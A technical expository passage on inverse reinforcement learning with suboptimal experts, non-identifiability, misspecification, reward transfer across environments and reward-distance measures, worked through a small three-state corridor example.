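One common way to handle a suboptimal expert is to let the expert violate the constraints by a limited amount. Ratliff and colleagues did this in 2006 by adding slack variables, which measure how far each constraint is from holding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, credit them with the first explicit treatment of suboptimal behaviour. The other common approach is a probabilistic model of noisy choice, in which the expert takes better actions more often but not always.

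The simplest way to add slack is to accept every reward under which the demonstrator's return falls short of the best attainable return by at most ε. This shortfall is called the reward's non-compatibility. Starting from state 1, the demonstrator who errs in state 2 moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 and never reaches state 3. Under the true reward, (0, 0, 1), the demonstrator's discounted return is 0, while always going right would give a return of 0.5, so the observer must set ε to at least 0.5 to keep the true reward.

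The observer must also fix the scale of the reward, because shrinking a reward shrinks the shortfall. Under the reward (1, 0, 0), the demonstrator falls short by 2/3, so the observer rejects that reward. Scaling it down to (0.75, 0, 0) keeps the same preference but reduces the shortfall to exactly 0.5, so the observer accepts it.

Under Kim and colleagues' rule that rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, setting ε = 0.5 reduces the corridor's constraints to R₁ − R₂ ≤ 0.75. This excludes only 1/32 of the candidate rewards, those that put nearly all the reward on state 1. Enough slack to keep the true reward also keeps almost every other candidate, so one poor demonstrator reveals very little about the true reward.

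### Who supplies ε?

The recordings do not include the value of ε. With ε = 0, an observer of this demonstrator would still find informative rewards, such as (0.4, 0.6, 0), under which moving between states 1 and 2 is strictly the best plan from state 1. The contradiction in the original inequalities came from the demonstrator's choice in state 3, which never appears in recordings that start in state 1. So a good fit at ε = 0 does not mean the demonstrator is optimal.

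Kim and colleagues assume that the observer has an upper bound, ε, on each demonstrator's shortfall. If the observer has no such bound, they suggest tuning ε, starting with a mild value and lowering it while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. They list a more principled method as future work. Even an observer with good information about skill may struggle to set ε, because it is in units of the unknown reward. A racing team knows its drivers' lap times, for example, but converting seconds into those units requires already knowing part of the reward.

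### Weaker experts alongside an optimal one

Racing teams also employ drivers of different abilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* considers what weaker experts, such as test drivers and juniors, add when the observer already has recordings of an optimal one. For each weaker expert, the observer knows a number ξ (xi) such that the weaker expert's value from every state is within ξ of the optimal expert's.

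This information limits ζ, the loss from taking another action once, which an optimal expert's choices leave unbounded except by the limits on the reward. A weaker expert loses ζ(s, a) each time it takes an inferior action, so its total loss from a given state is the expected value of

ζ(s₀, a₀) + γζ(s₁, a₁) + γ²ζ(s₂, a₂) + …

along its own path. A reward is consistent with everyone's behaviour if it satisfies Metelli and colleagues' formula for the optimal expert and this sum is at most ξ from every starting state. The new conditions are linear in ζ.

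Suppose the observer of the corridor has an optimal expert, who always goes right, and a weaker one, who goes left in state 2. Starting from state 2, the weaker expert makes this mistake immediately and then every second step, with a total weight of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Its loss is therefore 4/3 times ζ for "left" in state 2. If ξ = 1, that ζ can be at most 0.75, which is exactly its value under the true reward (0, 0, 1). A reward of 1 for every move right and 0 for every move left also makes the optimal expert optimal, but it gives ζ = 1, so the observer can now reject it.

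The weaker expert is informative only if it behaves differently from the optimal one, because the new conditions hold automatically when the two policies are identical. The conditions also exclude no reward function with values between 0 and 1 if ξ is at least 1/(1 − γ), since no policy's return can fall short of the optimum by more than that. The most useful weaker experts behave differently from the optimal one but achieve nearly the same return.

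Actions that a weaker expert rarely takes are less informative. If the expert takes an action on one in ten visits to a state, and seldom returns to that state, the upper bound on the action's ζ is about 10ξ instead of ξ. The observer also needs more recordings to estimate such an expert's behaviour. The paper proves that, in some problems with small ξ, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which the weaker experts take any of their actions.

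### No optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert and work only with imperfect demonstrators. Demonstrator k has occupancy measure d_k and a declared limit ε_k on its shortfall. A reward r is acceptable if some v satisfies

- (1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv − rᵀd_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k
- Mᵀv ≥ r.

This is the duality form of the expert's optimality, with the equation replaced by an inequality. The same v works for all the demonstrators because the best attainable return depends only on the reward. Returns here are multiplied by 1 − γ, so the corridor demonstrator's shortfall of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

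Each new demonstrator adds one constraint, so the set of acceptable rewards can only shrink. It shrinks strictly if and only if the new demonstrator's ε is below its largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. A simpler sufficient condition uses coverage. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited N state-action pairs between them and the new one spends a share α of its discounted time on other pairs. The set shrinks if

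ε < α/N.

The proof assigns a reward of 1/N to each of the N visited pairs and zero to every other pair. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so the reward is in the set, and the new demonstrator falls short of optimal by α/N. With 50 visited pairs and a new demonstrator that spends a fifth of its time on other pairs, ε must be below 0.004. The bound is small because rewards that sum to 1 are small on average.

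The constraints can still exclude the true reward if the observer declares an ε that is too small. The recovery theorems assume that every declared limit is at least as large as the demonstrator's actual shortfall under every reward the observer hopes to recover.

### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure success by the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall from optimal across the set of acceptable rewards. If that shortfall is zero, the policy is optimal under all of them.

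Their first theorem covers demonstrators who are nearly optimal, at least on average. Take any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and the same average of their ε's. The gap is at most

(sum of absolute differences between the average occupancy and the optimal one) + (average ε).

The average policy's shortfall is at most the average ε. Because no reward exceeds 1, switching to the optimal policy's occupancy changes the return by at most the sum of absolute differences between the two occupancies.

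The second theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Let r̃ be a bad reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator and a reference reward r′ with these properties:

- The optimal policy is optimal under r′.
- Under r′, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its declared limit ε and does not exceed it.
- The optimal policy beats the demonstrator by more under r̃ than under r′.

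Under r̃, the optimal policy's shortfall exceeds δ, and the optimal policy beats the demonstrator by more than ε − δ. The demonstrator's shortfall is the sum of these two amounts, so it exceeds ε and the demonstrator's constraint excludes r̃. If every bad reward is excluded in this way, the gap is at most δ. Finitely many demonstrators suffice if the same condition also holds for rewards under which the optimal policy's shortfall is exactly δ.

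These conditions are hard to meet. If the optimal policy uses a state-action pair that no demonstrator visited, the reward spread evenly over the visited pairs stays in the set and penalizes the optimal policy. For the corridor demonstrator, this reward gives 1/2 for "right" in state 1 and 1/2 for "left" in state 2. Under this reward, always going right falls short by 0.25, whatever ε is.

The gap also cannot reach zero while every ε is positive. Suppose we mix any bad reward with the uniform reward, giving the bad reward a weight equal to the smallest ε. The uniform part treats all policies alike, so the mixture multiplies every shortfall by that weight. Every shortfall was at most 1, so every demonstrator now meets its limit, yet the optimal policy still falls short. Requiring rewards to sum to 1 doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the total reward but not the differences between rewards,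 which affect behaviour.

### Keeping out uninformative rewards

The uniform reward is always in the set and contributes nothing to the gap, so Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a poor baseline policy when choosing a reward. They also propose two kinds of extra constraint.

One is a coverage penalty. It requires

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] + δ

for every pair that no demonstrator visited. Any policy then falls short by at least δ times the share of its time spent on unvisited pairs, minus the smallest ε. This discourages rewards that favour behaviour nobody showed, but it can also penalise the right behaviour. If the corridor's only demonstrator never goes right in state 2, the penalty counts against the move that leads to the reward.

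The other constraint, also linear, uses comparisons between demonstrators. If the observer knows that demonstrator i beats demonstrator j by at least some amount, then rᵀ(d_i − d_j) must be at least that amount. These margins add up along a chain of comparisons. If Ana beats Ben by at least 0.1 and Ben beats Cem by at least 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3 under every acceptable reward, which rules out constant rewards.

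Lazzati and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose shortfall lies in a known range from L to U. A positive L also excludes constant rewards, because every demonstrator has zero shortfall under them. But the acceptable rewards may no longer form a convex set. The shortfall is the largest of many linear functions of the reward, so it is at least L when any one of them reaches L, and which one does can differ between rewards.

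Their one-step task with two actions, worth θ and 0 in every state, shows the effect. Suppose there are ten equally likely starting states, and the demonstrator takes the first action in nine of them and loses between 0.05 and 0.08 on average. Either θ is between 0.5 and 0.8, so the first action is better and the demonstrator made one large mistake, or θ is between about −0.09 and −0.06, so the second action is better and the demonstrator made nine small mistakes.

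### Experiments with imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Demonstrators used the portals they knew about and otherwise took the best route without them. Each provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and every ε was 0.1. The comparison method was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a model of noisy choice to everyone's recordings together. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

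| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th knows the first k portals | Slack constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The k-th knows the first k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Slack constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first two rows, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal, so the last two rows are more interesting. There, each demonstrator knows only one portal. The constraint method still combines what they know, but the maximum entropy method hardly improves, because it gives more reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walk past most portals.

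I would treat the size of the improvement with some caution. A constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, so the scores mean little without the baseline objective. A shortfall also cannot exceed the largest single reward, so with ε = 0.1 the constraints can exclude only reward functions that give more than 0.1 to some state-action pair. The average reward over the grid's 2,000 pairs is just 0.0005.

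The second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained the model to score responses and tested whether it preferred a correct response to one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. The demonstrators' mistakes were unusually easy to recognise, because they wrote "unknown" where a human rater who doesn't know the right tool may confidently name the wrong one.

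### Preferences or irrationality?

Slack limits how far a demonstrator may fall short of optimal, whatever the reason. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can never learn the reasons from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can return the same policy for every reward. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot use the policy to rule out any reward.

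More data does not solve this problem, because it remains even when the observer knows the person's complete policy. Acting cautiously does not solve it either. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Regret here is the difference between the best return and the assistant's return.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

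- The person has no preferences and follows the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the opposite of that reward and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these from the policy. Any other explanation must also generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than they are. A sensible explanation, with real goals and recognisable biases, contains more information and is probably longer. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way.

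The simplicity results are semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They argue that the results hold for any reasonable language, but nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

They propose adding normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One example is a limit, ε, on the shortfall. If ε is small compared with the range of possible returns, the observer can reject the reversed twin, because a person with the opposite goals would be doing terribly. The second absurd explanation survives even when ε = 0, since a person who is rewarded for whatever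 they do is always optimal. Restricting the reward to states excludes this explanation in many environments, but that restriction is another assumption. The objection therefore shows that ε cannot come from the behaviour it helps to explain, but not that inferring rewards is hopeless.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

An observer's assumptions about how the expert chooses a policy may be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is harmless. The observer has a model f that predicts a policy for each reward, while the expert follows another rule g. The observer finds a reward for which f predicts the expert's policy. The model is robust to g if every such reward is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order. Skalse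 and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between possible next states without changing the average.

If a model recovers a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the model is correct, then it is robust to g exactly when the expert always behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. For example, suppose the observer assumes that the expert chooses actions noisily, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), but uses half the correct β. Doubling the reward exactly offsets this error, so the observer gets only the scale of the reward wrong.

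The same result means that an observer who assumes an optimal expert cannot treat any of the expert's actions as mistakes. Suppose the model predicts that the expert chooses evenly among all optimal actions. Rewards with the same optimal policies then predict the same behaviour. If the expert departs from that prediction, the model can explain this only with a reward that has different optimal policies, as happened when the corridor expert erred in state 3.

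Noisy-choice models are also vulnerable to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that no model is robust to a wrong discount factor if potential shaping leaves its predictions unchanged, which is true of all the standard models. Suppose the observer of the corridor assumes γ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.49. Adding 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the behavior the observer's model predicts. In the real corridor, only 0.49Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would leave behavior unchanged, so the addition acts as an extra reward of 0.01Φ(s′) on each move. If Φ is 100 in state 1 and zero elsewhere, this is an extra 1 for each move that ends in state 1, enough to make an agent whose reward was (0, 0, 1) stay there forever.

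A limit such as Rmax would exclude this reward, because the shaping term reaches −100. The result is therefore compatible with Metelli and colleagues' stability proof, which limits the size of rewards and measures how far the consistent set moves. Robustness in Skalse and Abate's first sense is all or nothing, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they examine how large the errors can become. They conclude that a very mild mistake in the model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

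## Testing a recovered reward and narrowing the set

An observer can test a recovered reward in four ways, each taking more effort than the one before:

1. **Recompute the inequalities.** Work out every margin from the transition probabilities and confirm that none is negative. This catches coding mistakes, such as a transposed matrix. The zero reward passes.
2. **Look for zero margins.** If every margin is zero, the reward is trivial. A zero margin in a single state means that the reward does not explain the expert's choice there.
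3. **Solve the forward problem.** Compute an optimal policy for the reward and compare it with the expert's. If every margin is positive, an exact solver must return the expert's policy, so a mismatch points to a bug. Where actions tie, the solver may choose differently from the expert without any error.
4. **Change the environment.** Compute the optimal policy for the reward under different transition probabilities, and compare it with what the expert does there.

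A reward can pass the first three checks and fail the fourth, because the first three test whether the expert's policy is optimal in the original environment. Testing on held-out recordings does not help if they come from that environment too.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two rewards may have optimal policies that differ only in states the expert never demonstrated. In a new environment, differences between rewards can change the optimal policy even if the observer has seen the expert's choice in every state of the original one.

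### A blocked corridor

Suppose a wall blocks the way from state 2 to state 3 of the corridor, so that "right" in state 2 leaves the agent where it is. An agent that starts in state 1 or 2 can no longer reach state 3. It can stay where it is or cross to the other state, so it should settle in whichever of the two has the higher reward. Three rewards that fit the original expert now give different advice:

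| Reward | Margins in the original corridor | Where to settle in the blocked one |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 1) | 0.1, 1.1, 1 | State 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 1.5, 2.5, 1 | State 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | Either |

Suppose (0.4, 0, 1) is the true reward, but the observer trains an agent on (−1, 0, 1), which Ng and Russell's programme returns for some values of λ. Under the true reward, staying in state 1 is worth 0.8, but the agent goes right and gets 0.4. Moving from state 2 to state 1 is worth 0.4, but the agent stays and gets 0, so it loses 0.4 from either state. The wrong reward has larger margins in the original corridor than the true one, so large margins are not evidence that a reward will transfer.

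The original inequalities compare R₁ with the average of R₂ and R₃, never with R₂ alone, because an agent that leaves state 1 can always go on to state 3.

An observer can discover this gap without watching the expert again. In both the old and new environments, the difference between the values of two fixed policies is linear in the reward, so a linear programme can find the largest and smallest differences over the consistent set. In the blocked corridor, an agent in state 1 gains R₁ − R₂ by always going left instead of always going right. For consistent rewards between −1 and 1, this gain ranges from −2, at (−1, 1, 1), to 1, at (0, −1, 1). Because the gain can be negative or positive, the expert's original behaviour does not determine whether the agent should go left or right.

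If the agent has to act anyway, the observer needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Lazzati (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proposes using the reward centroid. The agent goes right under the corridor's centroid, (−5/12, −1/6, 1/2). State 2 is also the better choice for two thirds of the consistent rewards in the cube, so going right is reasonable, but it still loses 0.4 if the true reward is (0.4, 0, 1).

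### A second observation

It is better to watch the expert in the blocked corridor. If it goes left from both states, then R₁ ≥ R₂, and the two observations together leave

R₂ ≤ R₁ ≤ (R₂ + R₃)/2.

This excludes (−1, 0, 1) but keeps (0.4, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Under (0, 0, 1), the expert would be indifferent in the blocked corridor. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the share of reward vectors that fit falls from 1/4 to 1/12. Fixing the scale with R₂ = 0 and R₃ = 1 leaves one unknown, R₁, which lies between 0 and 1/2.

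A second observation can also show that no informative reward fits, even when the first observation alone could not. The expert who turns back in state 3 of the original corridor is optimal only if R₁ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂. If the same expert also goes left in the blocked corridor, all three rewards must be equal. In that case, either the expert is not optimal, its reward depends on something other than the state, or its goals changed between the two observations.

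### Which ambiguity can experiments remove?

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which covers scale, added constants and trivial rewards, remains after any number of experiments. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has not yet tried an environment in which two candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. For rewards on states, Amin and Singh prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. They therefore aim to recover the reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

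An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely can do this quickly:

- Pair up the states, and in each pair let the expert either stay or switch to the other state. Its choices reveal the better state of each pair, so one experiment halves the list of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
- Make the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, offer the expert a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The expert gambles if p is greater than the state's rescaled reward and stays if p is smaller.
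- Adjust p separately in each state, halving the range of possible rewards with each experiment.

With 100 states, the observer needs at most seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to find every reward to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows like log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε. In the corridor, where R₁ is between 0 and 0.5 after two observations, an expert whose true R₁ is 0.4 would refuse gambles with p = 0.25 and p = 0.375, then accept one with p = 0.4375. These choices place R₁ between 0.375 and 0.4375.

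Few experimenters have such control. A psychologist can build walls in a mouse's maze but cannot make the mouse jump from one corner to another. For an observer with a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule, which picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the consistent set. For example, the blocked corridor reduces the share of rewards that fit from 1/4 to 1/12 if the expert goes left, but only to 1/6 if it goes right, so the guaranteed reduction is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. If the best possible strategy guarantees a certain total reduction with n experiments, the greedy rule needs about 4.6n to guarantee a reduction that falls short of it by at most 1% of the starting volume.

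They tested the rule on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which one state had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer saw the expert's complete policy in each maze and used a version of Ng and Russell's programme that takes the smallest margin in each state over all the mazes so far. With a single maze, the largest error in any state's reward was above 5, even for the best pairing of one of 100 random mazes with one of ten values of λ. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced the error to 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. It did this without an exhaustive search, comparing only ten randomly generated mazes in each round.

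### Learning from surprises

A household robot or a self-driving car cannot usually choose its environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that faces a sequence of tasks and acts on a person's behalf in each. The reward in a task has a known part, such as a bonus for parking the car, and an unknown part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the learner's policy falls short of the best return by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. In the blocked corridor, a learner using the reward (−1, 0, 1) goes right. The person objects to the loss of 0.4 and demonstrates going left, and the learner learns that R₁ ≥ R₂.

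The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward it still considers possible, and behaves optimally for the reward c at its centre. Let θ be the true unknown reward, R the known task reward, and x* and x the occupancies of the person's policy and the learner's. Each mistake then gives

(R + θ)·(x* − x) > ε and (R + c)·(x* − x) ≤ 0.

The left-hand inequality holds because the person objected, and the right-hand one because the learner's policy was optimal for c. Subtracting gives (θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε, in which the task reward has cancelled. The learner can therefore cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre, discard the half that does not contain θ, and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. No cut ever removes a reward within ε/2 of the true one, so the volume cannot shrink for ever and the number of mistakes has a limit,

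2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε).

Here d is one less than the number of states, because fixing one state's reward at zero removes the freedom to add a constant to every reward. The unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes with three states and about 119,000 with 100 states, which is more than a person would tolerate. Some growth with d is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues prove that any learner can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the related problem of choosing among options with known features, and they extend this lower bound to MDPs.

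A learner that chooses the tasks itself needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. It lets the person choose in each state between staying and moving to a reference state, and adjusts the known task rewards to search for all the unknown rewards at once.

A learner that rarely surprises the person may still not know the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never err again, without learning more about what the person wants. The guarantee also relies on the person noticing every serious mistake. When the person can give only single trajectories, Amin and colleagues have the person start each one from the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state.

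### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can identify the reward up to a constant, without a long series of experiments. Their expert is entropy-regularised, which means that it maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, and so takes every action with positive probability:

π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

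The values here include the bonus, and the observer knows β. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + (1/β) log π(a | s).

This is Metelli and colleagues' formula with ζ(s, a) = −(1/β) log π(a | s). The policy π determines every ζ, unlike an optimal expert's policy, so only V remains unknown.

In a second environment, the same reward can be written in this form with different values Ṽ. Setting the two expressions equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. If every solution has the same V, or the same Ṽ, up to a constant, the reward is known up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition through potential shaping. Identification fails if the same reward can be shaped with a non-trivial potential in each environment, whether the two potentials are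 equal or different, to give identical results.

For rewards that may depend on the action, the original and blocked corridors fail this test. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for "right" in state 1 and by 0.5 for "left" in state 1, and falls by 0.5 for "left" in state 2. This change is potential shaping in both corridors, because the wall does not affect any move into or out of state 1, so the expert's behavior stays the same in each. If the second corridor instead swaps the effects of "left" and "right", the six equations leave only constants undetermined. Keeping the original moves and changing the discount factor also works in the corridor.

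If the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough to identify it. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if different actions from the same state can lead to them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. With deterministic moves, the expert's policy identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. In the corridor, the actions in state 1 lead to states 1 and 2, and those in state 2 lead to states 1 and 3, so all three are linked. If the expert is optimal instead, a quarter of all rewards remain possible in the same corridor, so identification depends on the assumed form of the expert's randomness.

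A unique solution to the equations also doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer well. Suppose the second corridor swaps the two actions only one time in a thousand. The equations still identify the reward, but solving them magnifies small errors in the observed log-probabilities about a thousandfold. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, based on principal angles, which generalise the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The larger the second principal angle between the transition laws, the better a reward learned from both environments transfers to a new one.

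### Transfer from a limited number of demonstrations

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Its method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where the estimate is weakest. Once the initial estimate is good enough, the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For any other environment, the bound on the loss has an extra term for features of the reward that none of the available environments test, and more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

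The experiments used random MDPs with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied here by 100:

| Method | Training environments evenly diverse | Training environments unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, without the initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
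| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The copied policy did better than the reward learned in one environment, where the observer had too little information to recover the right reward.

In a second experiment, with 100 mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes where walls cut off every goal. An entropy-regularised expert moves at random in these mazes, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. An expert that only maximises reward could do anything there, so its behaviour would not support that conclusion.

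*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) improves the transfer step by solving the equations for the source and target environments together. The more obvious procedure has two steps: estimate the reward in the source environment, then plan with it in the target environment. In that procedure, a small error in the source equations affects the answer in direct proportion. The joint method removes this proportional effect. Experiments with a simulator of sepsis treatment support this comparison.

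### Comparing a recovered reward with a known one

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true reward and can measure how far off the recovered one is. The most direct measure is policy regret, which is how much lower the expected true return is for a policy trained on the recovered reward than for an optimal policy. It shows how much the error hurts performance, but only in the environment where the researcher computes it.

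*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance called EPIC, which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward r with

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are independent random draws. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to r, all the terms in Φ cancel. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. *STARC* (2023), which sets out a general framework for such distances, describes EPIC as the same three operations: remove shaping, divide by size and measure what is left.

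For a reward that depends only on the next state, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that EPIC needs only the correlation of the original rewards. The same is true when the reward depends only on the current state, so EPIC distances in the corridor are easy to compute. If the true reward is (0.4, 0, 1) and all three states are equally likely draws, the results are:

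| Recovered reward | EPIC distance | Largest regret, original corridor | Largest regret, blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 1) | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 or 0.4, depending on ties |
| (−0.1, 0, 1) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.4 |

The reward closest to the truth, (0.6, 0, 1), is the only one that violates the original inequalities. It overstates the reward for state 1 just enough to keep the agent there. The other three rewards make the expert optimal in the original corridor but can lead to larger losses when the wall is added.

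In the experiments reported in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted the return of policies trained on it, even in unseen environments. But the distance depends on how often each state is sampled. If the samples include only states 1 and 2, the ones that matter in the blocked corridor, the distance from the true reward is 0 for (0.6, 0, 1) and 1 for (−1, 0, 1).
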